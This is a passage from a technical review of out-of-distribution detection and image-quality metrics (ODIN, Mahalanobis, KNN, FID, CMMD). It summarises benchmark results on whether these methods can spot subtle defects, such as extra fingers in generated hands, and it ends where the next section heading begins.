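Convexity describes images poorly, since the pixel-by-pixel average of two hands in different poses looks like a double exposure. The minimum distance τ is a more plausible assumption, and Garov and Chaudhuri's procedure for that case amounts to accepting every object within τ of a training sample. But a sound hand and its six-fingered version may be closer together in pixels than two sound hands in different poses, so τ has to be small and the samples have to cover the normal hands densely. If normal hands can vary in 20 independent ways, with ten distinguishable steps for each, full coverage takes 10²⁰ samples. Measuring distance between features instead reduces the number of dimensions, but a defect that leaves the features unchanged is then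 at distance zero, so no positive τ exists.

Fang and colleagues similarly find that detection is learnable under suitable conditions when the abnormal data are far from the normal data. They leave the theory of near cases open, and the defects a good generator produces are about as near to normal data as abnormal data can be.

In *Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning*, Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) note that OOD detection with two outcomes, normal or abnormal, can be viewed as learning from positive examples only. When a learner sees examples of both kinds, a class of rules is learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite. The VC dimension is the largest number of points that the rules can label in every possible way. With positive examples only, the class of all finite intersections of the rules must also have a finite VC dimension, a known result that Ben-David and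 colleagues take as their starting point. They prove that a further condition is necessary if the learner must output a rule from the original class. This condition limits how much of the region outside the evidence the chosen rules accept.

The intersection requirement explains why the dilution problem is hard to fix without examples of defects. A detector that flags high values along one direction in feature space divides that space with a flat boundary. Such rules have finite VC dimension, so a detector can learn the right boundary from labeled sound and defective hands. But their intersections include polygons with any number of sides, which have infinite VC dimension. Without assumptions about the distribution, no number of sound hands guarantees that the detector will learn the boundary. The same is true of a detector that uses a generative model's likelihood, if it learns from normal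 data alone.

A better representation can make the same problem easy. Suppose the input is the finger count, and the rules have the form "accept counts from a to b". The intersection of two such ranges is either another range or empty, which meets the requirement, so the learner can accept every count between the smallest and largest in its sample. If the sample contains only five-fingered hands, even just one, the learner accepts 5 and rejects 6.

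## Controlled experiments on altered and unfamiliar photographs

Theory alone can't establish how much information about a defect survives in a trained classifier's features. Experiments on photographs give some indication, because the experimenter knows how the abnormal images differ from the normal ones, such as by showing dogs instead of cats or skin with ink on it. But none of these experiments uses generated images or gives an object the wrong number of parts while keeping its details normal, so any conclusion about six-fingered hands is an inference from a related case. The experiments also cover only accidental differences, and someone who deliberately optimises a small change to an image can defeat these detectors too.

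### New classes and new styles

A test with unfamiliar classes is hard to interpret if the images also differ in style. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2024), in *ImageNet-OOD*, built a dataset that avoids this problem. They took new classes from ImageNet-21K, the larger collection that ImageNet's 1,000 classes come from, whose makers gathered all the images the same way. They then discarded any classes that might overlap with the familiar ones. For example, they removed "frozen dessert" because ImageNet already has ice cream, and "viola" because people mistake violas for violins. They spent about 26 hours on manual selection and review, which left 31,807 images in 637 classes.

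They then compared these images with ImageNet-R, a dataset of familiar classes in unfamiliar styles, such as paintings and cartoons. They divided each dataset into 100 groups by each image's distance from the nearest ImageNet photograph, measured using the features of a separate network trained without labels. A ResNet-50 classifier supplied the detection scores. At similar distances, recent detectors were better at flagging the new styles than the new classes, and they showed this bias more strongly than MSP did.

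The scores can be sensitive to small changes in a photograph. Slightly zooming in on a photograph of an ostrich did not change the classifier's label and lowered its confidence only from 1.00 to 0.98. Yet the photograph's rank relative to the ImageNet-OOD images fell by 38.4% with ViM, a score that combines features and logits, and by 39.6% with ReAct, which caps unusually large features before computing the logits.

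Yang and colleagues tested nine detectors, including Mahalanobis but not ODIN, on 13 network architectures. They found that the newer scores were barely better than MSP at detecting the new classes. They attribute the newer detectors' lead on earlier benchmarks to familiar images that the classifier mislabels. MSP tends to flag these images, whereas the newer scores treat them as normal. Treating them as normal raises the AUROC without catching any more unfamiliar images.

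These results show that when a benchmark's images differ in both class and style, a detector's success may be mostly due to style. They don't predict how well a detector would do on a six-fingered hand from a good image generator, because the hand has neither a new class nor a new style.

### Features the classifier never needed

A small experiment by Li and colleagues more closely resembles the extra-finger problem. They trained a ResNet-18 to 95% accuracy on three CIFAR-10 classes (airplanes, cats and trucks), then used its features to detect photographs of dogs. The Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 53.7%, barely better than chance. When they plotted the features along their two main directions, the dogs overlapped almost entirely with the cats.

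This is probably because a classifier can tell cats from airplanes and trucks without learning what distinguishes a cat from a dog, just as a classifier can recognize a hand without counting its fingers. But the experiment doesn't prove that the features lacked the information. A score can be near chance because noise obscures the useful directions, and a plot of two directions doesn't show the others.

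For classifiers trained on all of ImageNet, Li and colleagues tried to separate these two explanations. They used two ResNets and two vision transformers, which are networks that divide an image into patches and relate the patches to each other through attention. The abnormal images came from ImageNet-OOD, Textures (pictures of surface patterns) and iNaturalist (photographs of plants and animals). For each combination they computed three AUROCs:

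1. The Mahalanobis score on all the features.
2. The Mahalanobis score on a reduced set of directions. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation, was run on the normal and abnormal features together. Li and colleagues kept the first 32, 64, 128 or 256 directions, whichever gave the highest AUROC.
3. The Oracle, the linear classifier trained on both normal and abnormal features.

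Suppose the three values were 75%, 87% and 92% (invented numbers). The 8 points between the Oracle and a perfect score would count as error from indistinguishable features. The 12 points gained by reducing the directions would count as error from irrelevant features, and the remaining 5 points would have other causes.

Choosing the directions with knowledge of the abnormal images raised the Mahalanobis AUROC by more than 10 points on average. For the vision transformers, this closed nearly all the gap between the Mahalanobis score and the Oracle. Much of the error therefore came from dilution, and the features contained useful information that the standard distance did not use. On the harder datasets, however, even the Oracle could not fully separate normal from abnormal images.

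With the smaller vision transformer, the 32 directions selected using ImageNet-OOD improved detection of ImageNet-OOD images but significantly worsened detection of images from Textures and iNaturalist.

The covariance matrix can be part of the problem. Li and colleagues gradually replaced it with the identity matrix, which turns the Mahalanobis distance into ordinary Euclidean distance. With ResNet-50 features, this steadily raised the AUROC on ImageNet-OOD, even though the original matrix fit the normal features better.

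### Confident mistakes

Another weakness of logit-based scores is that they measure how uncertain the classifier is about the label, not whether the image is abnormal. Many ordinary ImageNet photographs show several objects, so more than one label fits and the classifier's prediction is uncertain. When Li and colleagues compared only these photographs with ImageNet-OOD, logit-based scores had an AUROC of about 60%.

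The opposite error also occurs. A small network trained on cars and trucks classified dogs as trucks, with nearly the same confidence as for real trucks. Large ImageNet classifiers were similarly confident about pictures of stripes from the Textures dataset, and every logit-based score was close to chance at detecting them.

Li and colleagues tested 14 pretrained networks on ImageNet-OOD, Textures and iNaturalist. They measured FPR95, the share of abnormal images accepted as normal when the threshold is set to accept 95% of normal images. The average was 66.5% with the maximum softmax probability (MSP), and above 60% with each of the largest logit, the energy score and the entropy of the softmax values. The comparison did not include ODIN, but ODIN relies on the same kind of information, apart from its change to the input.

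The second error is the more relevant one for an extra finger, which gives the classifier no reason to doubt the label "hand".

### Ink, colour charts and grey squares

Unfamiliar classes change the whole subject of a photograph, whereas many defects affect only a small part of it. In *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) studied small foreign objects in medical and industrial images. The title refers to a psychology experiment in which people counting basketball passes failed to notice someone in a gorilla suit. The researchers hypothesized that detectors detect an object more easily if it resembles the part of the image the classifier relies on.

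Their largest test used photographs of skin. They trained networks on 25,266 images without ink, rulers or colour charts to classify lesions as malignant or benign. The abnormal images contained either ink marks or colour charts, and the charts covered less than 10% of the picture. They called a chart "similar" if its average colour was less than 90 units from that of the average lesion, which is reddish brown with red, green and blue values of (176, 116, 77). Red charts, at a distance of 81, are similar. Black charts average (66, 61, 60), which gives a distance of √(110² + 55² + 17²) = 124, so they are dissimilar.

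They also recoloured the charts digitally, which changes the colour but keeps the shape and texture. The AUROCs for a ResNet-18, averaged over 25 training runs, were:

| Abnormal images | MSP | ODIN | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red ink | 69.8% | 72.8% | 77.0% |
| Green, purple or black ink | 68.7% | 72.4% | 63.6% |
| Red, orange or yellow charts | 57.5% | 59.7% | 96.7% |
| The same charts, recoloured black | 55.3% | 56.9% | 93.8% |
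| Green, blue, black or grey charts | 55.4% | 57.0% | 95.4% |
| The same charts, recoloured to match a lesion | 61.7% | 62.3% | 96.1% |

ODIN was not far above chance on the charts, which a person can easily see. Mahalanobis detected the charts well but did much worse on ink. The choice of network also mattered. With VGG16, an older architecture, the Mahalanobis score reached only about 74% on the charts and 52% on ink of dissimilar colours. Missing such images matters because the ResNet-18's diagnostic accuracy fell by 20 points on images with purple ink and by 9 points on images with black ink.

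The evidence for the colour effect is uneven. Anthony and colleagues emphasise that the Mahalanobis AUROC was 31.5% higher for red ink than for black. But only 22 images had red ink alone, compared with 839 that had only black. Their confidence intervals and significance test cover variation between training runs, not variation from using a different set of 22 images. Recolouring the charts gives a cleaner comparison with many more images, and the effect is smaller there. It changed the Mahalanobis AUROC by 2.9 points in one direction and 0.7 in the other.

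A similar test on metal nuts adds little evidence. It used just eight images of each ink colour, and the two colours were almost equally far from the colour of the nuts. The paper's tables are also inconsistent about which colour counts as similar.

An experiment with chest X-rays gives stronger evidence about the cause because it changes what the classifier learns. The networks learned to recognise enlarged hearts, which appear bright in an X-ray. Anthony and colleagues added squares covering 1% of the image at random positions. As the squares went from bright to dark, the Mahalanobis AUROC fell by an average of 6.31%. After they retrained the networks on X-rays with the hearts darkened, the AUROC instead fell by 4.28% as the squares went from dark to bright.

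Across 40 detectors on the skin images, a dissimilar ink colour lowered the AUROC by an average of 7.1 points for feature-based scores and 1.5 points for scores that use the output or last features. The feature directions that responded most to ink colour tended to be those in which normal images already varied widely, with a rank correlation of 0.47. Anthony and colleagues propose that this variation explains the drop. The Mahalanobis distance divides by it, so a large change in colour may add little to the score.

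Results also depend heavily on the layer. Red ink was easier to detect than purple or black at most layers of the ResNet-18, but not at all of them. The published AUROCs come from the setting that worked best on each type of abnormal image, so a detector whose layer has to be chosen in advance would probably do worse.

These results complicate the common assumption that abnormal images are harder to detect the more they resemble the training data. But they don't show that matching the colour of the other fingers makes an extra finger easy to detect. Ink and charts are foreign to a skin lesion, whereas an extra finger looks like something the classifier has seen in every normal hand.

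### Handwritten digits and noise

Detectors can also miss images that are nothing like the training data. Peng, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Semantic Hegemony*, call this the "Simplicity Paradox". They used a Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-100 and compared several scores, including KNN, the distance from an image's features to those of its k-th nearest training image. The AUROCs were:

| Abnormal images | MSP | Mahalanobis | KNN |
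|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 99.4% | 43.4% | 95.4% |
| House numbers | 71.4% | 89.9% | 90.3% |
| LSUN scenes, cropped | 88.6% | 47.6% | 82.0% |
| LSUN scenes, resized | 78.7% | 91.7% | 94.3% |

The Mahalanobis score ranked handwritten digits as more normal than photographs from CIFAR-100, while the much simpler MSP separated the two almost perfectly. For house numbers, Mahalanobis did better than MSP. The two LSUN rows are the most striking because their subject matter is the same, yet the Mahalanobis result was either excellent or below chance depending on whether the scenes were cropped or resized.

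Peng and colleagues attribute the weakness of distance scores to neural collapse, the tendency of features from the same class to cluster late in training. Most of the remaining variation then lies in a few directions that separate the classes. In their network, the variance in these main directions was about 490 times the variance in all other directions combined. A handwritten digit may differ from the photographs mainly in the minor directions, where even an unusual deviation adds little to the total distance.

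This is a reasonable explanation for KNN, which uses ordinary distance. It explains the Mahalanobis failures less well, because dividing by the variance gives minor directions more weight. Anthony and colleagues' explanation for ink is the opposite, that important changes are hidden in directions of high variance. Both explanations can be true in their own cases. If so, no fixed weighting of the features suits every kind of abnormality, which Li and colleagues also found when their selected directions failed to transfer.

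The "paradox" also depends on the claim that the same detectors are good at detecting subtle differences in meaning. Peng and colleagues assert this, but their CIFAR tests use digits, letters, house numbers, textures and scenes, all of which differ obviously from CIFAR photographs. The pattern also varies between networks. With a DenseNet, KNN accepted only 1.6% of the handwritten digits at the 95% threshold, while MSP accepted 82.9%.

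They also tested seven degradations of CIFAR-100 photographs:

| Degradation | MSP | Mahalanobis | KNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 79.7% | 91.1% | 93.4% |
| Low contrast | 70.7% | 84.1% | 84.9% |
| Frost | 69.5% | 80.5% | 82.6% |
| Zoom blur | 68.7% | 76.1% | 76.6% |
| Average of all seven | 74.0% | 84.1% | 86.4% |

Distance scores beat MSP in every test, but their AUROCs don't reflect their high error rate. At the 95% threshold, Mahalanobis still accepted 60.1% of the degraded images on average, and MSP accepted 84.3%.

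### Do better scores help?

ODIN and Mahalanobis are old, and newer scores may do better. Peng and colleagues propose one called D-KNN, which splits the features into main and minor directions, measures the nearest-neighbour distance in each part, puts both distances on a common scale and averages them. For the CIFAR-100 Wide ResNet, the average FPR95 over seven abnormal datasets fell from 36.8% with KNN to 26.7% with D-KNN, and for handwritten digits it fell from 31.3% to 2.3%.

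The benefit was much smaller on ImageNet, where the average fell from 57.1% to 54.6%. Peng and colleagues describe this as the best average, but ReAct's was lower in their own results, at 53.6%. On ImageNet-O, a set of deliberately difficult images, D-KNN raised the FPR95 from 64.9% to 74.5%. The improvement for noisy images is also smaller than it appears in the abstract, where Peng and colleagues cite a rise in AUROC from 79.7% to 94.9% under Gaussian noise. The 79.7% is for MSP, and plain KNN already reached 93.4%.

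Combining scores doesn't reliably help either. Li and colleagues added the normalised MSP and Mahalanobis scores, which improved detection of Textures for some networks but had no clear advantage on iNaturalist or ImageNet-OOD. ViM was similarly inconsistent, as was Relative Mahalanobis, a variant designed to reduce the influence of irrelevant features. For vision transformers, Relative Mahalanobis made little difference or worsened detection.

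Anthony and colleagues tried removing the five directions that responded most strongly to colour. They identified these directions using the charts, then tested the correction on ink. It narrowed the gap between similar and dissimilar colours there for several feature-based scores, but not all. The method required examples of abnormal images sorted by colour, so the detector's designer had to know what kind of variation to look for.

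### Larger models and more training

Larger networks and broader training clearly help. The FPR95 values below, from Li and colleagues, compare an ordinary ResNet-50 with ViT-G/14 DINOv2, a very large vision transformer pretrained on images from across the internet:

| Network | Abnormal images | MSP | Largest logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet-OOD | 77.4% | 80.4% |
| ViT-G/14 DINOv2 | ImageNet-OOD | 56.2% | 44.8% |
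| ResNet-50 | Textures | 66.2% | 54.4% |
| ViT-G/14 DINOv2 | Textures | 48.0% | 34.4% |

Even with the large network, the better of these two scores missed almost half of the ImageNet-OOD images. The Oracle trained on that network's features was still more than 5 points below a perfect AUROC, and the best detector was well below the Oracle.

Some of the progress may come from familiarity with the test images. Li and colleagues tested 54 networks and found that those with higher ImageNet accuracy generally had higher AUROCs. But on ImageNet-OOD, networks pretrained on ImageNet-21K had much higher AUROCs with almost no change in accuracy. ImageNet-OOD is drawn from ImageNet-21K, so those networks had already encountered the supposedly unfamiliar classes. By analogy, a large model might detect extra fingers if its training had required it to count them, but size alone doesn't guarantee that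 it would.

More training data can weaken some detectors. Ensembles and Bayesian methods train or approximate many versions of a classifier and treat disagreement between them as a warning. With more normal data, the versions agree more, including on abnormal images. In a small experiment with airplanes, dogs and trucks, Li and colleagues found that detection got worse as the training set grew, until the methods did little better than a single classifier.

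Changing how the classifier is trained can improve one detector and worsen another. When Anthony and colleagues randomly altered the brightness, contrast and saturation of their training images by a small amount, the Mahalanobis AUROC rose from 77.0% to 85.6% on red ink and from 63.6% to 70.9% on the other inks. ODIN's AUROC on red ink fell from 72.8% to 63.7%. Stronger alterations improved Mahalanobis further but lowered the classifier's accuracy by 5.5 points.

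### Training on outliers

Outlier exposure shows the classifier abnormal images during training. It uses the usual cross-entropy loss for normal images and adds a second loss for outliers that rewards equal probabilities for all classes. Li and colleagues applied it to a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. Detection improved on most of the six abnormal datasets, but not on handwritten digits, which looked very different from the outliers used in training. However, accuracy on altered or restyled photographs of the familiar classes fell by more than 10%.

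A more direct option is to add an extra class for everything abnormal. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the examples of "other". The network correctly rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but did poorly on hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines. A defective hand is an even harder case, because it is far closer to a normal hand than to any outlier in a general collection of photographs. To catch one this way, the training outliers would probably have to include defective hands.

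## Tests on generated images

BROAD ("Benchmarking Resilience Over Anomaly Diversity"), a 2023 benchmark by Guille-Escuret and colleagues, tests detectors on generated images and four other kinds of abnormal image. The normal images are ImageNet photographs, and the detectors' scores come from two ImageNet classifiers, a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer (ViT).

The generated images came from two systems. BigGAN, which was trained on ImageNet, is a generative adversarial network (GAN), a generator trained to produce images that a second network can't distinguish from real ones. Stable Diffusion 2 turns text into images, and Guille-Escuret and colleagues prompted it with the names of the ImageNet classes. Each system supplied 25,000 images, 25 per class.

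ODIN ran with default settings (T = 1,000 and ε = 0.0014), and the Mahalanobis score in the table below averaged all layers equally. Nobody tuned either detector on the benchmark's abnormal images, although ODIN's defaults came from earlier tuning on novel classes. The AUROCs were:

| Abnormal images | ODIN, ViT | ODIN, ResNet-50 | Mahalanobis, ViT | Mahalanobis, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
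| Novel classes | 91.7% | 73.6% | 89.2% | 72.7% |
| Adversarial attacks | 52.3% | 54.4% | 85.6% | 71.5% |
| Generated images | 62.7% | 61.5% | 72.5% | 60.9% |
| Degradations | 79.7% | 88.5% | 95.6% | 89.4% |
| Photographs with two or more familiar classes | 70.8% | 64.5% | 26.1% | 30.0% |

On average, both detectors did worse on generated images than on novel classes, and much worse than on degradations. Results varied widely within each category. With the ResNet-50, ODIN's AUROC was 99.0% for heavy Gaussian noise but 68.7% for a change in brightness. It was 12.9% for one attack aimed directly at that network, probably because the attack pushed the network towards confident wrong answers, and ODIN treats confidence as a sign that an image is normal.

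### BigGAN and Stable Diffusion

The figures for generated images are averages of two very different results. The table below lists those results separately and adds two newer scores. GradNorm uses the size of the network's gradients, and DICE keeps only the most important weights in the last layer.

| | ResNet-50, BigGAN | ResNet-50, Stable Diffusion | ViT, BigGAN | ViT, Stable Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
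| Images classified as the intended class | 88.6% | 47.4% | 86.3% | 55.8% |
| AUROC of MSP | 41.4% | 69.8% | 54.8% | 74.7% |
| AUROC of ODIN | 44.5% | 78.5% | 49.2% | 76.3% |
| AUROC of Mahalanobis, all layers | 40.7% | 81.1% | 54.1% | 90.8% |
| AUROC of GradNorm | 75.7% | 55.5% | 73.8% | 70.6% |
| AUROC of DICE | 51.2% | 67.6% | 86.3% | 69.4% |

With the ResNet-50, 12 of the benchmark's 17 individual scores had an AUROC below 50% on BigGAN images, so they tended to rank these images as more normal than real photographs. The ResNet-50 gave the intended label to 88.6% of BigGAN's images but only 74.2% of real ImageNet photographs (first row). BigGAN seems to produce unusually typical examples of each class, which may explain the low AUROCs, because classifier-based scores rate typical examples as more normal.

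Stable Diffusion's images were easier to detect, but the ResNet-50 gave more than half of them a label other than the intended one. Some of these images may show the wrong thing, since a class name such as "crane" has two meanings, and others may have an unfamiliar style. The detectors could have flagged images for either reason without detecting any malformed objects.

Many methods do significantly better than chance on Stable Diffusion images, but only a few do on BigGAN images, although Guille-Escuret and colleagues conclude that many do regardless of the generator. One of the few, DICE with the ViT, reached 86.3% on BigGAN but averaged only 55.7% on novel classes, so success at one task doesn't imply success at the other.

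### Familiar objects in one photograph

The photographs with more than one familiar class resemble semantic corruptions in that every object is familiar and only the combination is unusual. Guille-Escuret and colleagues took them from COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes. They identified 17 classes that COCO shares with ImageNet, such as cups, laptops and bananas, and chose the 2,000 photographs in which the second-largest class took up the most space. For this test, they compared these photographs only with ImageNet photographs of the same 17 classes.

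COCO photographs also differ from ImageNet ones in angle, distance and lighting. As a control, Guille-Escuret and colleagues collected another 2,000 COCO photographs that each showed only one of the classes. The all-layer Mahalanobis score was close to chance on these, with an AUROC of 46.7% for the ViT and 47.1% for the ResNet-50. The extra object lowered the AUROC further, to 26.1% and 30.0%, so the score tended to rate the unusual photographs as more normal than the normal ones.

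They don't explain this result, but average pooling offers a possible reason. Suppose that each object alone would give a vector of d features, scattered around its class average with variance 1 in each direction. Its expected squared distance from that average is d. If pooling averages the vectors of two objects, the scatter partly cancels and contributes only d/2. Being halfway between two class averages adds D²/4, where D is the distance between them. The photograph with two objects therefore looks more normal whenever

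D²/4 + d/2 < d, or D² < 2d

With 2,048 features, this holds for any D below 64. Early layers should meet the condition most easily because they separate the classes least. The calculation suits the ResNet better than the ViT, whose score uses a single summary vector built through attention. The ViT's results also depend on the layer. Using its last layer alone, the Mahalanobis AUROC for these photographs was 63.4%.

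ODIN did better than chance on this test, probably because a second familiar object makes the classifier less certain of its label. The test is only partly comparable to semantic corruption, since a cup next to a laptop doesn't break any rule.

### Combining the scores

Because each score failed on at least one category, Guille-Escuret and colleagues combined several of them. They computed up to eight scores for each of 45,000 held-out ImageNet photographs, kept the photographs that the classifier labeled correctly, and fitted a mixture of ten Gaussian distributions to their scores. The mixture model flags a new image if its combination of scores is improbable, even if each score is ordinary on its own. Fitting the model requires no abnormal images.

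The table compares the ensemble designed for each network with the best individual score in each category:

| Abnormal images | ViT, best single score | ViT, ensemble | ResNet-50, best single score | ResNet-50, ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novel classes | 97.4% | 95.0% | 81.6% | 80.4% |
| Adversarial attacks | 85.6% | 82.7% | 71.5% | 75.2% |
| Generated images | 77.8% | 78.5% | 65.6% | 62.4% |
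| Degradations | 95.6% | 92.8% | 91.4% | 90.6% |
| Two or more familiar classes | 72.5% | 73.3% | 67.5% | 60.8% |
| Best average over all five | 77.6% | 84.4% | 71.9% | 73.9% |

No single score achieves all the "best" figures, so the last row is the fairest comparison. The ensemble gained 6.9 points with the ViT but only 1.9 with the ResNet-50. Guille-Escuret and colleagues report a gain of 4.04 points for the ResNet-50, but they compare it with ReAct, even though SHE has a better average in their own table. The ensembles also took about 11 times as long as running the classifier once, though a faster version with five scores added only 19% to 25%.

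For BigGAN, the ResNet-50 ensemble was still below chance, at 47.7%. The ViT ensemble reached 71.3%, well below DICE alone. If most of the component scores for an image fall in the normal range, modeling them jointly may not recover the missing information.

### "Generated" does not mean "defective"

BROAD labels every image from a generator as abnormal, whether or not it has defects. A low AUROC may therefore mean that the detector missed defects or that the images were good. A high AUROC may mean only that the detector picked up a texture or style that the generated images share.

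A hypothetical example shows how misleading the figure could be. Suppose 10% of a generator's images are defective. Detector A ranks every defective image as more abnormal than every photograph, but can't distinguish the sound generated images from photographs. Its AUROC on a benchmark like BROAD is 0.1 × 100% + 0.9 × 50%, or 55%. Detector B scores 90% by responding to a texture that all the generated images share. B gets the higher score even though it can't pick out the defective images, which A does perfectly.

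Neither BROAD nor the studies of generated images described below test whether ODIN or Mahalanobis can distinguish defective images from sound ones by the same generator. Fu and colleagues' labeled hands would suit such a test. Until someone runs it, the claim that these detectors miss extra fingers in generated images remains an inference.

### FID compares whole sets of images

Researchers who build image generators routinely use a classifier's features to judge quality, but they do so for whole sets of images. The usual measure is the Fréchet inception distance (FID). Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance*, describe the procedure:

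1. Run a large set of real images and a large set of generated ones, typically 50,000 each, through Inception-V3, an ImageNet classifier.
2. Take the 2,048 pooled features just before the logits.
3. Compute the mean vector and covariance matrix of each set, μ_r and Σ_r for the real images and μ_g and Σ_g for the generated ones.
4. Treat both sets as Gaussian distributions and compute the distance between them:

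FID = ‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_r Σ_g)^½)

Tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Lower values of the formula are better. If the features are uncorrelated, the formula reduces to the squared difference between the two means plus the squared difference between the two standard deviations, summed over all features.

FID and the Mahalanobis score both summarise classifier features by a mean and a covariance. Unlike the Mahalanobis score, FID ignores classes and doesn't rescale the features by their variation. It also gives one number for the entire set, so it can't identify which images are defective.

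The FID may also barely change when some of the images are corrupted. Suppose the features are uncorrelated, each with standard deviation s, and a sixth finger shifts one of them by 3s. If 10% of the generated hands have a sixth finger, the mean of that feature moves by 0.3s and its standard deviation rises to about 1.35s. Together these add 0.21s² to the FID. If the standard deviations of the other 2,047 features are 5% lower than in the real images for some unrelated reason, they add 5.1s². Removing every extra finger would then improve the FID by only about 4%.

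### Visible distortions that FID misses

Kynkäänniemi and colleagues examined which parts of an image affect FID. They computed the statistics of 49,999 generated images, added one more and used gradients to map the regions of the new image that influenced FID most. For generated portraits, these regions were typically outside the face. ImageNet has no class for people or faces, but it has classes for seat belts, bow ties and mortarboards, and FID was most sensitive to the areas where such objects appear.

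They then tried to lower the FID without changing any image. From 250,000 images by StyleGAN2, a widely used GAN, they selected 50,000 (with repeats) whose feature statistics matched those of the real data. To check whether the selection was really better, they recomputed the distance using features from three other networks. One was another ImageNet classifier. The second, SwAV, had learned from images without class labels, and the third, CLIP, had learned to match images with captions. The distances changed as follows:

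| Images | Inception-V3 (standard FID) | ResNet-50 classifier | SwAV | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | −66.4% | −37.0% | −12.7% | −4.3% |
| Cats | −63.0% | −41.8% | −9.4% | −10.7% |
| Places | −72.3% | −38.5% | −16.7% | −11.1% |
| Dogs | −42.2% | −17.1% | −5.8% | −4.9% |

The selected images did not look clearly better, even though FID fell by 60%, which would normally count as a major advance. The images the procedure favoured most and those it favoured least contained realistic and visibly flawed pictures in roughly equal proportions. This is probably the most relevant FID result for subtle defects, because it shows that moving the features closer to those of real images need not remove the flawed pictures. In another comparison, Kynkäänniemi and colleagues saw a CLIP distance fall by about 40% as the images visibly improved, which is evidence against the objection that CLIP distances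 are just less sensitive.

FID can also rank two generators incorrectly. *Rethinking FID* (Jayasumana, Ramalingam and colleagues, 2024) compared the text-to-image model Muse with a version stopped early to make its images worse. Raters saw pairs of images for 1,633 prompts and preferred the full model by 92.5% to 6.9%, yet the worse model had the better (lower) FID, 18.4 against 21.4. *SDXL* (2023) reports a similar conflict. People clearly preferred SDXL to two earlier versions of Stable Diffusion, but FID ranked it last.

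Jayasumana and colleagues also distorted images by adding noise to the compressed code from which a network called VQGAN reconstructs a picture. At the first few noise levels, FID improved as the distortion increased. These distortions may resemble semantic corruption more than pixel noise does, since VQGAN still has to turn the altered code into a picture. But they affect every image in the set, whereas a good generator's defects may affect only some.

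Despite these problems, Kynkäänniemi and colleagues consider FID dependable for tracking a single training run and for spotting outright failures. The problems arise mainly when researchers use it to compare generators that differ in design or training.

### Equal means and covariances

FID misses some differences between sets of images because its formula compares only means and covariances, not because of the classifier. A feature that equals −1 for half the images and +1 for the other half has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A feature that follows a standard bell curve has the same mean and standard deviation, so the formula gives a distance of zero between the two. Jayasumana and colleagues showed this by moving four clusters of points steadily apart while keeping their overall mean and covariance fixed. The computed distance from the starting distribution stayed at zero.

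In *What FID Hides*, Chen (2026) produced the same effect with actual pixels. Starting from random noise, Chen adjusted 512 small images until the mean and covariance of their Inception features matched those of ImageNet photographs. The images still looked like noise, but their FID was 24.7, compared with 58.6 for 512 held-out real photographs. The real photographs scored so badly because FID is inflated in small samples. A generator would be unlikely to produce such images by accident, so the experiment shows that FID can fail this way, but not how often it does in practice.

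This blind spot doesn't directly apply to the Mahalanobis score. A single image far from every class average gets a poor score, even if the whole set has the correct mean and covariance.

### Changing the feature network

According to *TRIG* (2026), most studies of the reliability of these metrics criticise the Inception features, not the comparison itself. Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023) ran the largest test of other features in *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics*. They produced 100,000 images with each of 41 generators and showed samples to more than 1,000 paid participants. In each trial, a participant saw one image and had to say whether it was real or generated. A generator whose images caused more errors counted as more realistic.

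No common metric computed from Inception features correlated strongly with these judgments, except on the small CIFAR-10 images. People found images from diffusion models the most realistic on three of the four datasets, but FID often gave GANs better scores. Differences in the variety of the images didn't explain this disagreement. When Stein and colleagues kept the FID formula but replaced Inception with DINOv2, a vision transformer trained without labels, the distance agreed much better with human judgment.

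How a network is trained seems to matter more than its age or size. ConvNeXt, a newer classifier trained on a larger version of ImageNet with more classes, focused on isolated objects much as Inception did. DINOv2 usually responded to the structure of the whole image as well as its main objects. CLIP focused on the main objects, which Stein and colleagues attribute to training captions that leave out fine detail. SwAV, which Kynkäänniemi and colleagues had suggested as an alternative, matched human judgments relatively poorly.

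Jayasumana and colleagues changed both the features and the formula. Their metric, CMMD, uses CLIP features and a distance called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD² = average of k(x, x′) + average of k(y, y′) − 2 × average of k(x, y)

Here x and x′ are features of two real images, y and y′ are features of two generated images, and k measures similarity, falling from 1 towards 0 as two feature vectors move apart. The result is zero only if the two distributions of features are identical, so matching means and covariances is not enough. CMMD ranked the two versions of Muse in the same order as people did, and it rose steadily as the VQGAN distortions increased.

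A metric can fail because of its formula or because its features lack information, and fixing one problem doesn't fix the other. Chen found that even with features from DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2, the Fréchet distance could fail to distinguish distributions constructed to have matching means and covariances. *CADMA* (2026) points out that CMMD, like FID, combines realism and variety in a single number. *Diversify Diffusion with Temperature Sampling and Variance-Corrective Time Shifting* (2026) calls CMMD the modern standard but reports that it penalises the paper's method for achieving its aim.

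Combining metrics doesn't reliably help either. *Evaluating Text-to-Image and Text-to-Video Synthesis with a Conditional Fréchet Distance* (2025) fitted a weighted sum of FID and CLIPScore, which measures how well an image matches its prompt. The sum's rankings of images matched people's 60% of the time on the dataset used for fitting, but only 30% on another.

The recent experiments did not include the newest generators. Chen's 2026 study used five families of pretrained generators, from BigGAN to the diffusion model DiT-XL/2 and the related SiT-XL/2, all published by 2024. As generators improve, the remaining defects may be rarer and more local, and they would then have less effect on a score for the whole set.

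The agreement between DINOv2 and people was also measured on whole generators. A generator that makes realistic skin, lighting and backgrounds can rank highly on both measures and still produce some hands with six fingers. Stein and colleagues also tested precision, a metric that checks each generated image separately and counts it as realistic if its features are close enough to those of a real image. High precision did not consistently go with images that people mistook for real, even with feature networks whose Fréchet distance agreed with people. Features that can rank generators may therefore be unreliable for judging individual images.

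## Controlled experiments on graphs

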